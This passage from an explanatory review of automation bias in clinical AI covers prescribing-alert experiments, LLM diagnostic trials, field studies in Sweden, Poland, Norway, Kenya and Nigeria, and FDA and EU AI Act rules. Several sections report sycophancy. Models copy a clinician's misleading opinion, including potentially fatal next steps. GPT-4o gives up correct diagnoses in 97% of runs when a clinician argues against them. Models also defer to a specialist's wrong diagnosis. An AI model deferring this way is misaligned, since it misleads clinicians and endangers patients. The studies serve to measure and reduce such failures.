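| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The wrong alerts caused both omission and commission errors. The two kinds of error may be connected, because a student who saw the false alert could have assumed that the software had found the only problem on the list.

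Scenario complexity made no significant difference. Simple scenarios had six pieces of information and three medicines, while complex ones had 17 pieces of information and eight medicines. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79% of the simple scenarios and 75% of the complex ones. They also missed it in 79% of a third set of scenarios, in which the software interrupted them with a dose calculation while they were looking up a drug.

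Complexity and interruptions may still cause errors in clinical work, because the extra information and the single interruption in this experiment may not have made the task much harder. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 46% of simple scenarios, 48% of complex ones and 55% of interrupted ones, and these differences were not significant either. A ward doctor, by contrast, may face several interruptions in an hour and is responsible for patients who will take the drugs.

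The instructions also warned students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself. In a later analysis of the same experiment, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that students checked prescriptions less when they had decision support. When the alerts were wrong, less checking was associated with more errors. Careless students may both check less and make more mistakes, so the link may not be entirely causal. But a general reminder to double-check did not protect most of the students.

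### Deciding before seeing the advice

A more specific method is to have the clinician settle on an answer before the software shows its own. She then can't mistake the AI's idea for hers, and she can look for errors where the two answers disagree. She will still miss errors that she and the AI share, because those cause no disagreement.

The main trial of this method with an LLM did not find that it improved results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using their usual reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, after which they could revise their answers. The system could show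 either group a table of where the physician and the AI agreed or differed, with comments on each diagnosis.

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%. The difference of 3.0 percentage points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

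These results provide little evidence about catching errors. The researchers planted none, and the AI alone averaged 87%, compared with 75% for the physicians' own first answers. A physician who copied such good advice without thinking would score well, so an order that encouraged copying could produce higher scores. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians may have deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first, but that finding was based on only a few people. A proper test would compare the two orders separately for right and wrong advice.

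A second opinion from the AI helped more often than it hurt. Among the physicians who decided first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

Both orders also produced larger gains than the 2023 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which ordinary GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by about two points on the same six cases. Everett and colleagues credit the structured workflow, since the physicians' unaided scores and the AI's own scores were similar in both trials. The physicians in the later trial were also more familiar with the technology. Only 8% of them were using generative AI for the first time, compared with about a third in the earlier trial.

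Deciding first takes time. Physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on each case when they decided first and 631 when they saw the AI first, but this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. At 92 seconds per patient, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need about half an hour more. If she records her first answer, the record may also have legal effects, which a later section covers.

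### When the model has seen the doctor's answer

The physicians who decided first also gave their answers to the model, and this seems to have changed its advice. The system's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases. When the model had received the physician's three diagnoses, its list included all of them in 48% of cases. Without any physician's answer, its list included all three of a comparable physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases.

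In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a clinician's opinion affects a model's answers, using 61 published case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. They ran eight models in 21 configurations, which differed partly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model analysed every case first without a clinician's opinion and then with one. The model and an expert clinician shared at least three diagnoses in 65.8% of runs without the expert's list and 93.5% of runs with it.

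Seeing the expert's list of diagnoses raised the rate at which models included the correct diagnosis in their own lists by an average of 20.4 percentage points, although they could achieve this by copying. A misleading list that left out the correct diagnosis lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

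The misleading opinions also contained harmful next steps, some of which clinicians judged could lead to death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

An AI's agreement is therefore weaker evidence if the AI has seen the clinician's answer. In the earlier invented example, a clinician was right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an AI in 90, with independent errors. When the two agreed, she was right 96% of the time. If the AI instead sees her answer and adopts it in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, they agree in 85 cases, and she is right in 71.25 of them, or 84%. If the AI always adopted her answer, its agreement would not be evidence that she was right, and she would still be right 75% of the time.

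Clinicians cannot reliably tell whether a model's diagnosis is right by arguing with it. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician dispute the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o always changed its answer when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also changed its answer 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Persuading GPT-4o therefore tells a doctor almost nothing about who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave up a correct diagnosis in only 6% to 7% of runs, but it accepted a valid correction in only 26% to 28%, so a doctor who fails to persuade it may still be right.

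The clinician's apparent authority also affects LLM accuracy. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five LLMs with a wrong diagnosis in the prompt. This lowered their accuracy, and attributing the same diagnosis to a specialist lowered it further, to 35.5%. The models stated about the same confidence for right and wrong answers, so their stated confidence would not have alerted a reader to the errors.

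A doctor can avoid most of the influence that she and the model have on each other by writing down her own diagnosis, giving the model only the patient's findings, and then comparing the two diagnoses. She would have to withhold hers at least until the model had given its own. Neither group in the trial by Everett and colleagues worked this way, because one saw the AI's answer before deciding and the other showed the AI their own answers first. Even with this method, the doctor could influence the model through the findings she chose to type. If she suspected a heart attack, she might describe the chest pain but forget to mention that the patient's blood pressure differed between arms.

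Lopez and colleagues tested ways to protect a model that is given the doctor's opinion. GPT-5's list of diagnoses included the correct one in 75.5% of runs when it worked alone, but in only 65.1% when it was given a misleading opinion. One method, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, closed this gap but did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

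Another method was to run the same case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that remained from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping about 73% of the helpful ones. Software could do this automatically with more computing, but a doctor could hardly do it by hand.

### A traffic light beside the advice

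Warnings can direct clinicians' checking without asking them to work through every case twice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint by Qazi and colleagues, tested this on 72 physicians trained in using LLMs. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors.

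Physicians in the warning group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. They also saw a percentage and a coloured light next to each recommendation, which showed three LLMs' average confidence in it. According to the trial's registered plan, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was between that accuracy and 100%, and green only at 100%.

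The warning group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the difference in those cases would be about 15 points. But the lights could also have led physicians to follow correct recommendations more often, which would raise the average without helping anyone catch an error. The accuracy figure and the lights always appeared together, so the trial can't show whether either would have worked alone.

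The three rating models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 was rating its own advice. That may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors. In ordinary use the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, and it might rate them highly for the same reason it made them. The other two models could share some of its mistakes, because they learned from much of the same text. The lights may therefore be less accurate in a clinic than in the trial.

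### When the warning is wrong

A warning light can wrongly show green beside bad advice or red beside good advice. The trial's lights showed the models' actual ratings, and the researchers did not deliberately set any of them wrong, so the best available evidence on false signals comes from the prescribing experiment. That experiment also used warnings, but about the student's prescription rather than an AI's diagnosis.

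With no alerts, students caught 51% of the dangerous medicines. They caught 92% when the software flagged them but only 22% when it flagged a safe medicine instead. The silence of a warning system can evidently make people less careful than they would be without one. In general,

share of errors caught = s × r + (1 − s) × g

where s is the share of errors that the system flags, r the share of flagged errors that the clinician catches and g the share of unflagged errors that she catches. With the students' figures, software that flagged 90% of the dangerous medicines would raise the share caught from 51% to 85%. Software that flagged fewer than about 41% would do more harm than good, even before counting false alarms.

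A red light would probably need to be more reliable than that, because it shows only that something may be wrong, whereas a prescribing alert identifies the problem, such as an interaction between two drugs. If physicians caught 60% of the errors marked red and the other figures stayed the same, the light would have to flag more than 76% of errors to be better than no light.

False alarms also cause errors. After a false alert, students left out a safe medicine in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. When an AI is usually right, even a fairly good warning produces many false alarms. Suppose an AI is wrong in ten of 100 cases, and a warning light turns red for 80% of its errors and 20% of its correct answers. The light will mark eight bad recommendations and 18 good ones, so a physician who rejected everything marked red would lose more good recommendations than bad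 ones.

The colour rule also needs testing at each hospital. It compares the models' confidence in one case with ChatGPT's accuracy on test questions, and these may not be on the same scale. If that accuracy were 85% and the rating models' confidence were usually 90% or more, the light would rarely turn red. Researchers could test how physicians respond to wrong lights by showing the same recommendation with a green light to some physicians and a red light to others.

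### Training

Training is meant to make clinicians better at checking without changing the software. It is an obvious first step for a hospital, but it has little experimental support so far. Neither *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* nor the traffic light trial had an untrained group. The traffic light trial's plan required all participants to have at least ten hours of instruction, so the gain from the light was measured only in trained physicians, and untrained physicians might respond differently.

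An earlier trial in Pakistan compared trained physicians with and without an LLM, so it measured the value of the LLM but not of the training course. Comparing it with the US trial by Goh and colleagues, where most participants had not taken such a course, would not isolate the effect of training either, because the physicians, cases and country also differed.

Medical schools have begun to teach the subject. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on what AI can and can't do with a diagnostic exercise in a custom-built chatbot. Unlike a lecture alone, such an exercise can let students encounter a wrong suggestion and see how they respond. But second-year students have seen few patients, and a student who doesn't know that a torn aorta can cause unequal blood pressures won't spot an error that depends on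 that fact, however carefully she has learned to check.

A trial of training would also have to measure how participants respond to correct advice. A course that merely made doctors suspicious of AI could appear to work in a trial where half the advice was wrong, but do harm on a ward where the AI was usually right.

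## What has been observed in everyday care?

In everyday care the AI is usually wrong less often than in experiments, and clinicians may learn of a mistake months later or never. They may check more carefully because their decisions affect real patients, but they have less time to do it.

In breast screening, for example, radiologists rarely meet a serious AI error. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that radiologists there read hundreds of images a week, most of them without signs of cancer. In Norway, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the Transpara software, which scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between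 screenings.

If those percentages hold elsewhere, fewer than two women in 1,000 have a cancer that the AI scores below 10. A radiologist who reads 300 mammograms a week would see one such case about every two weeks, and about half of these cancers would be found only after the woman had received a clear result. By contrast, the AI missed cancers in 14 of the 60 mammograms in the experiment by Taib and colleagues.

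Because errors are rare and slow to emerge, most field studies compare results with and without AI. These studies can show whether the AI helps overall, but they seldom show what clinicians did when it was wrong.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest randomised test is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which analysed data from 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme. It used the same version of Transpara as the Norwegian study. One radiologist read mammograms that Transpara scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists also used the AI's output as decision support. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Sánchez summarises the results.

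| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the result with AI met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading.

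Screening can find cancers that would never have harmed the woman, which is called overdiagnosis, so more detection is not always better. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation for the increase in detection, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

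The results suggest that radiologists did not defer too much to the AI. If they had stopped looking carefully at mammograms with low scores, interval cancers should have become more common, especially as these mammograms no longer had a second reader. The radiologists and the AI together did better than two radiologists.

The totals don't rule out that radiologists using AI missed more of the cancers it scored low. If the Norwegian percentages applied to the Swedish comparison group, double reading found about 85% of the cancers that the AI would have given a score of 10, and 40% of those with lower scores. The overall sensitivity of 80.5% with AI could then mean that radiologists found 93% of the high-scoring cancers and still 40% of the low-scoring ones. But it could equally mean 96% and 30%, so that they missed a quarter of the low-scoring cancers they would otherwise have found. Researchers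 would have to report sensitivity separately for high- and low-scoring cancers to show which happened.

Another way to use AI in screening is to hide its score from the radiologists, so that a low score cannot make them less careful. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the mammogram went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This method still needs two radiologists per mammogram, so unlike MASAI, it does not save them time.

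### Polyps in the bowel

Computer-aided detection has also raised the adenoma detection rate in some colonoscopy trials. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which endoscopists find at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a trial by Repici and colleagues with 685 patients, it was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without. In a trial by Wang and colleagues with 1,058 patients, it was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without. Sánchez points out that the gain in the first trial came mainly from small adenomas and that neither trial measured bowel cancer or deaths.

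Other trials have found less benefit. In *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, a randomised trial, AI did not significantly improve the adenoma detection rate. Experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 44% of patients with AI and 43% without it. The rates for less experienced endoscopists were 42% and 27%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Colonoscopy trials reveal even less than MASAI about how doctors handle the AI's mistakes. A polyp that both the doctor and the software miss is not recorded, and it may take years to become cancer, if it ever does. Researchers could count such polyps only by examining the same patients again.

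### Does using AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

An endoscopist can catch polyps that AI misses only if she can find them without its help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a loss of this skill among 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after, when the endoscopists used AI for only some patients.

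The researchers analysed 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused this drop, the doctors found no adenoma in about one patient in 17 for whom they would have found one a few months earlier.

The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. For instance, the endoscopists may have been busier, since the study counted 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record.

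Even if the AI was responsible, the endoscopists may have become less attentive without losing any skill. People who are used to a box appearing around each polyp may search less actively on days without the boxes, but they might recover quickly. An earlier study by Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used detection software.

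A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill at finding polyps after endoscopists stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

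| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found significantly more polyps while using AI. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, although the data for the experienced group are compatible with a fall to about 23%.

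Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because they measured performance at different times. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A loss of skill that appears during AI use and fades afterwards would fit both results. It would still matter in a hospital where the software is available in only some rooms or sometimes breaks down.

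The difference may have other causes. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to depend on it. The less experienced ones were still learning. On average, about 17 months passed between their procedures in the first and last phases, and the practice they gained could have masked a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

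Two further studies offer weak evidence against a loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues (2026), whom Pedersen and colleagues cite, found that after a hospital introduced AI, detection without it did not decline, but their study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had learned with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, but their retrospective study compared only six endoscopists.

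All of these studies measured how well endoscopists work when the AI is off. They did not measure whether endoscopists using the AI still find the polyps it fails to mark, which they must do to avoid omission errors.

### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

The most extensive field evidence on LLM advice comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. As the officer types, a tool called AI Consult sends the record to GPT-4o, which checks the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. A green light means no problems were flagged, and a yellow light means there is advice the officer can open or ignore. A red light brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge, but she can then continue without changing anything.

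In a case described by Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri says she would have sent a child home if the tool had not prompted her to look again. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis, and he may need surgery. Clinicians remember cases like this one, but they may never find out when the tool shows a green light that should have been red.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the first large study, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians to receive the tool. Independent physicians then reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about five fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about seven fewer per 100 visits). OpenAI, which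 makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewers.

At first, clinicians often ignored the red warnings. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red light still on, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits ending with a red light fell to 20% among clinicians with AI and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% after the coaching began.

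The coaching seems to have reduced underreliance. But the ranking counted every remaining red light against the clinician, even if she had a good reason to overrule it. Such an incentive rewards agreement with the AI and could produce overreliance if the AI's advice worsened.

The reviewers still found a treatment error in 34% of visits in which the final treatment light was green, compared with 68% of visits in which it was red. These rates are imprecise because two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error.

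Clinicians with AI also began to trigger fewer red warnings. The share of their visits that started with one fell from 45% to 35% during the study but changed little in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues think that clinicians learned from the tool to avoid common mistakes, which would mean their skills improved rather than declined. Some clinicians may also have learned which details to write down to avoid a red warning.

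### The Kenyan trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) describes a later trial at Penda's clinics that tested whether patients did better when clinical officers worked with AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

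The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the group without AI. Patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

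Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases.

Most of these mistakes seem to have been underreliance. Even if every response that fully followed the advice was unjustified, at least 521 of the other 805 were too. Clinical officers may have had reasons they did not record, such as a patient who could not afford a test. But the pattern is very different from the one in experiments where half the advice is wrong. The trial included only 42 questionable warnings, so it provides little evidence about how officers respond to bad advice.

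### A second opinion in Nigeria

A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, came closer to measuring whether health workers can tell good advice from bad. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had 21 community health workers assess 660 real patients. Each worker wrote a care plan, read an LLM's comments on it and could then revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, so the LLM's advice could not harm anyone. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the work.

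The health workers said that the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. They reported an error by the LLM in only 0.5% of visits, but they may have been reluctant to report errors because they had to explain them in writing.

The physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the health workers' original plans, and the LLM's advice lowered that share by less than one percentage point. The LLM made almost four suggestions per patient. Abaluck and colleagues compared these with the physician's own plan and found that 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to it, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect.

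Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought them closer to the physician's plan and 34% of those that would have moved them further away. They rejected most of the advice, but their choices had almost nothing to do with its quality. The researchers used another LLM to classify the suggestions, and the physician's plan was not always right, so the small gap may understate how well the workers judged the advice.

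Sometimes good advice led to a worse plan. One health worker received LLM advice to start treatment only after a positive malaria test. She removed the test from her plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient had malaria, so the drug was right, but her plan no longer included any way to confirm the diagnosis.

The study also raises doubt about the benefits that reviewers saw in Kenya. Academic physicians who read only the notes of 59 of the Nigerian patients judged that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after the LLM's advice. Physicians who had examined the same patients judged that it fell by only 4 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The academics were more highly trained and may have recognised benefits that the others missed, particularly for patients with high blood pressure. But an LLM can also make a plan look better on paper without making it fit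 the patient, and the reviewers in Kenya had only the notes.

### Notes and messages that AI drafts

An LLM can also write part of the record. In the later Kenyan trial, clinical officers could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes. Agweyu and colleagues found that physicians rated the notes of officers with AI as more complete and more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Some of this improvement may have come from copied text, so better notes do not necessarily mean that the officers reasoned better.

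Agweyu and colleagues also cite a pilot trial in Japan in which notes written with an LLM's help were better than notes clinicians wrote alone, and no less accurate. But the average accuracy of the finished notes does not show how many of the LLM's mistakes the clinicians noticed before signing.

Checking a draft is a different task from checking a diagnosis. Suppose an LLM listens to a consultation and writes that the patient takes no regular medicines, although he mentioned a blood thinner. The doctor will notice the mistake only if she remembers what he said, and after a long clinic she may not. Once she signs the note, other clinicians will treat the statement as hers, and decision support software may use it when checking the next prescription. If the LLM makes the same mistake in a reply to a patient's message, the patient may act on it before another clinician has seen it.

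Hospitals can easily count how many AI drafts clinicians sign or send without changes, but some of those clinicians will have read the draft carefully and found nothing wrong. To measure how often errors get through, researchers would have to compare the final notes with recordings of the consultations, or plant errors in drafts for simulated patients and count how many the clinicians correct.

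## Who is responsible for the decision, and what do regulators require?

A doctor who signs a note drafted by an AI becomes responsible for its contents, including any mistakes she missed. Regulators and courts similarly treat the clinician as the decision-maker when an AI gives advice, and they assume that she can examine a recommendation and reject it.

To review a recommendation properly, a clinician needs to see the evidence behind it, know enough to judge that evidence, and have time to do so. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, receives two recommendations about each, and spends five minutes checking every recommendation would spend more than three hours a day on checks. She will probably check a few and judge the rest at a glance, which can be sensible when checking takes a lot of effort and errors are rare. But if a patient sues, the court will look closely at the one recommendation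 that went wrong.

She must also be free to refuse, which a staff ranking like Penda Health's can discourage.

### The US exemption

US law turns the assumption into a condition. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, which can require clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The rule is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*. Software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

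1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as an ECG tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

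The first condition rules out software that reads mammograms or marks polyps. The exemption therefore matters mostly for software that works from the patient's record, such as drug interaction alerts and lists of possible diagnoses.

The last condition concerns what the developer intends, so a product can meet it even if most clinicians accept its advice without checking. The FDA can bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In making that finding, the agency must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice. It must also publish its reasons and allow at least 30 days for public comment.

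### What counts as a chance to review

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, but it is not legally binding. The FDA issued this revised version on 6 January 2026 and a minor correction on 29 January.

The FDA (2026) recommends that developers meet the independent review condition by stating which patients and professionals the software is for and what information it uses. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the data they relied on. The software should flag missing or unexpected data for each patient.

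Two of the FDA's examples show which software it considers a device. In one, software lists treatments for kidney failure, identifies the guidelines it applies and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. A doctor can repeat that comparison herself, so the software is not a device. In the other, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the written report and the patient's record. The decision isn't urgent, and the developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the FDA considers it a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the test data or the main variables behind each recommendation.

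These disclosures would help with some of the problems described earlier. A doctor could discover that a vendor never tested its model on patients like hers, or that a risk score already includes the platelet count she was about to treat as separate evidence. The condition works best for software that applies a published rule. An LLM can explain how a patient's details match a guideline, but that explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The doctor can still check whether the guideline supports the recommendation, though she would repeat much of the work.

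The FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design meets the condition. A useful test would include wrong recommendations and count how many of them clinicians reject. Asking clinicians whether they understood the explanation would be much less informative.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The current guidance defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems, and it mentions both commission and omission errors. The FDA used the same definition in 2022 but drew stricter conclusions from it.

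| Subject | 2022 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a single recommendation | A device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Scores for the risk of a disease | A device | The same leniency for some scores, such as future heart disease risk, but not for a prediction about the next 24 hours |
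| Software for urgent decisions | A device | A device |
| When automation bias is more likely | When software gives one answer instead of a list, and when decisions are urgent | When decisions are urgent |
| Description of the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

Under the first change, software that gives a single recommendation can reach clinicians without FDA review. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that such software still fails the legal test for "non-device" status, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules, a choice it could reverse. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the change more broadly than the FDA's text does, as allowing such software to count as "non-device". The FDA made these changes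 without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for revisions of this size.

An experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives some support for dropping the claim about single answers. Radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses more often when these came at the top of a ranked list than when they came alone, so a list of options does not reliably protect clinicians. Sidley, another law firm, had already objected to the rule in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022), arguing that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most likely.

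The new leniency depends on somebody's judgment that only one option is appropriate, and that judgment can be wrong. One of the FDA's examples is software that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Suppose such software attributes a 60-year-old man's iron deficiency to his diet and wrongly rates bowel cancer as improbable. Because of that error, it will show only the dietary diagnosis, and the doctor who needs to catch the error will not see cancer listed as a possibility.

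The FDA still considers an alarm for sepsis or stroke a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for it. It also states that automation bias increases when action is urgent, but the evidence for this is thinner. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown made pathologists give the AI's estimates more weight but did not increase the number of harmful changes. The FDA's rule does not depend on that claim, because a nurse who has two minutes to respond to an alarm can't study how the vendor validated the model, however sceptical she is. Regulating the alarm as a device allows the FDA to examine the evidence beforehand.

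Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The citation is old, but clinical experiments have since supported the concern more firmly. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, for example, students missed dangerous medicines more often when the software flagged a safe one instead than when it gave no alerts.

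Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the less detailed descriptions of algorithms because they make it easier for companies to protect proprietary technology. The FDA says it wants to avoid overloading clinicians with information, and a busy doctor is more likely to read one page than 40. But a vendor could leave out the test results for a group of patients in whom its model performs badly, and the doctor would have no way of knowing. Gonzalez and Newberger also warn that software offering risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has validated it properly.

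### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

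Article 14 also names automation bias. The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

Awareness is a modest goal, since wrong advice misled many people who had been warned or trained. Lyell and colleagues told their students that the alerts were sometimes wrong, and the physicians in Qazi's trial had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs. A provider that only adds a warning to its manual would probably change little. The broader duty to make oversight effective could achieve more if regulators asked providers to show that clinicians catch the AI's errors.

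Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals, as "deployers" (organisations that use an AI system), to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gives a radiologist 30 seconds to review each scan with an AI tool might therefore have trouble arguing that it supported her oversight. National law, not the Act, determines whether an individual doctor was negligent.

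### The dates that apply to medical devices

Neither article applies to medical AI yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the Omnibus on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

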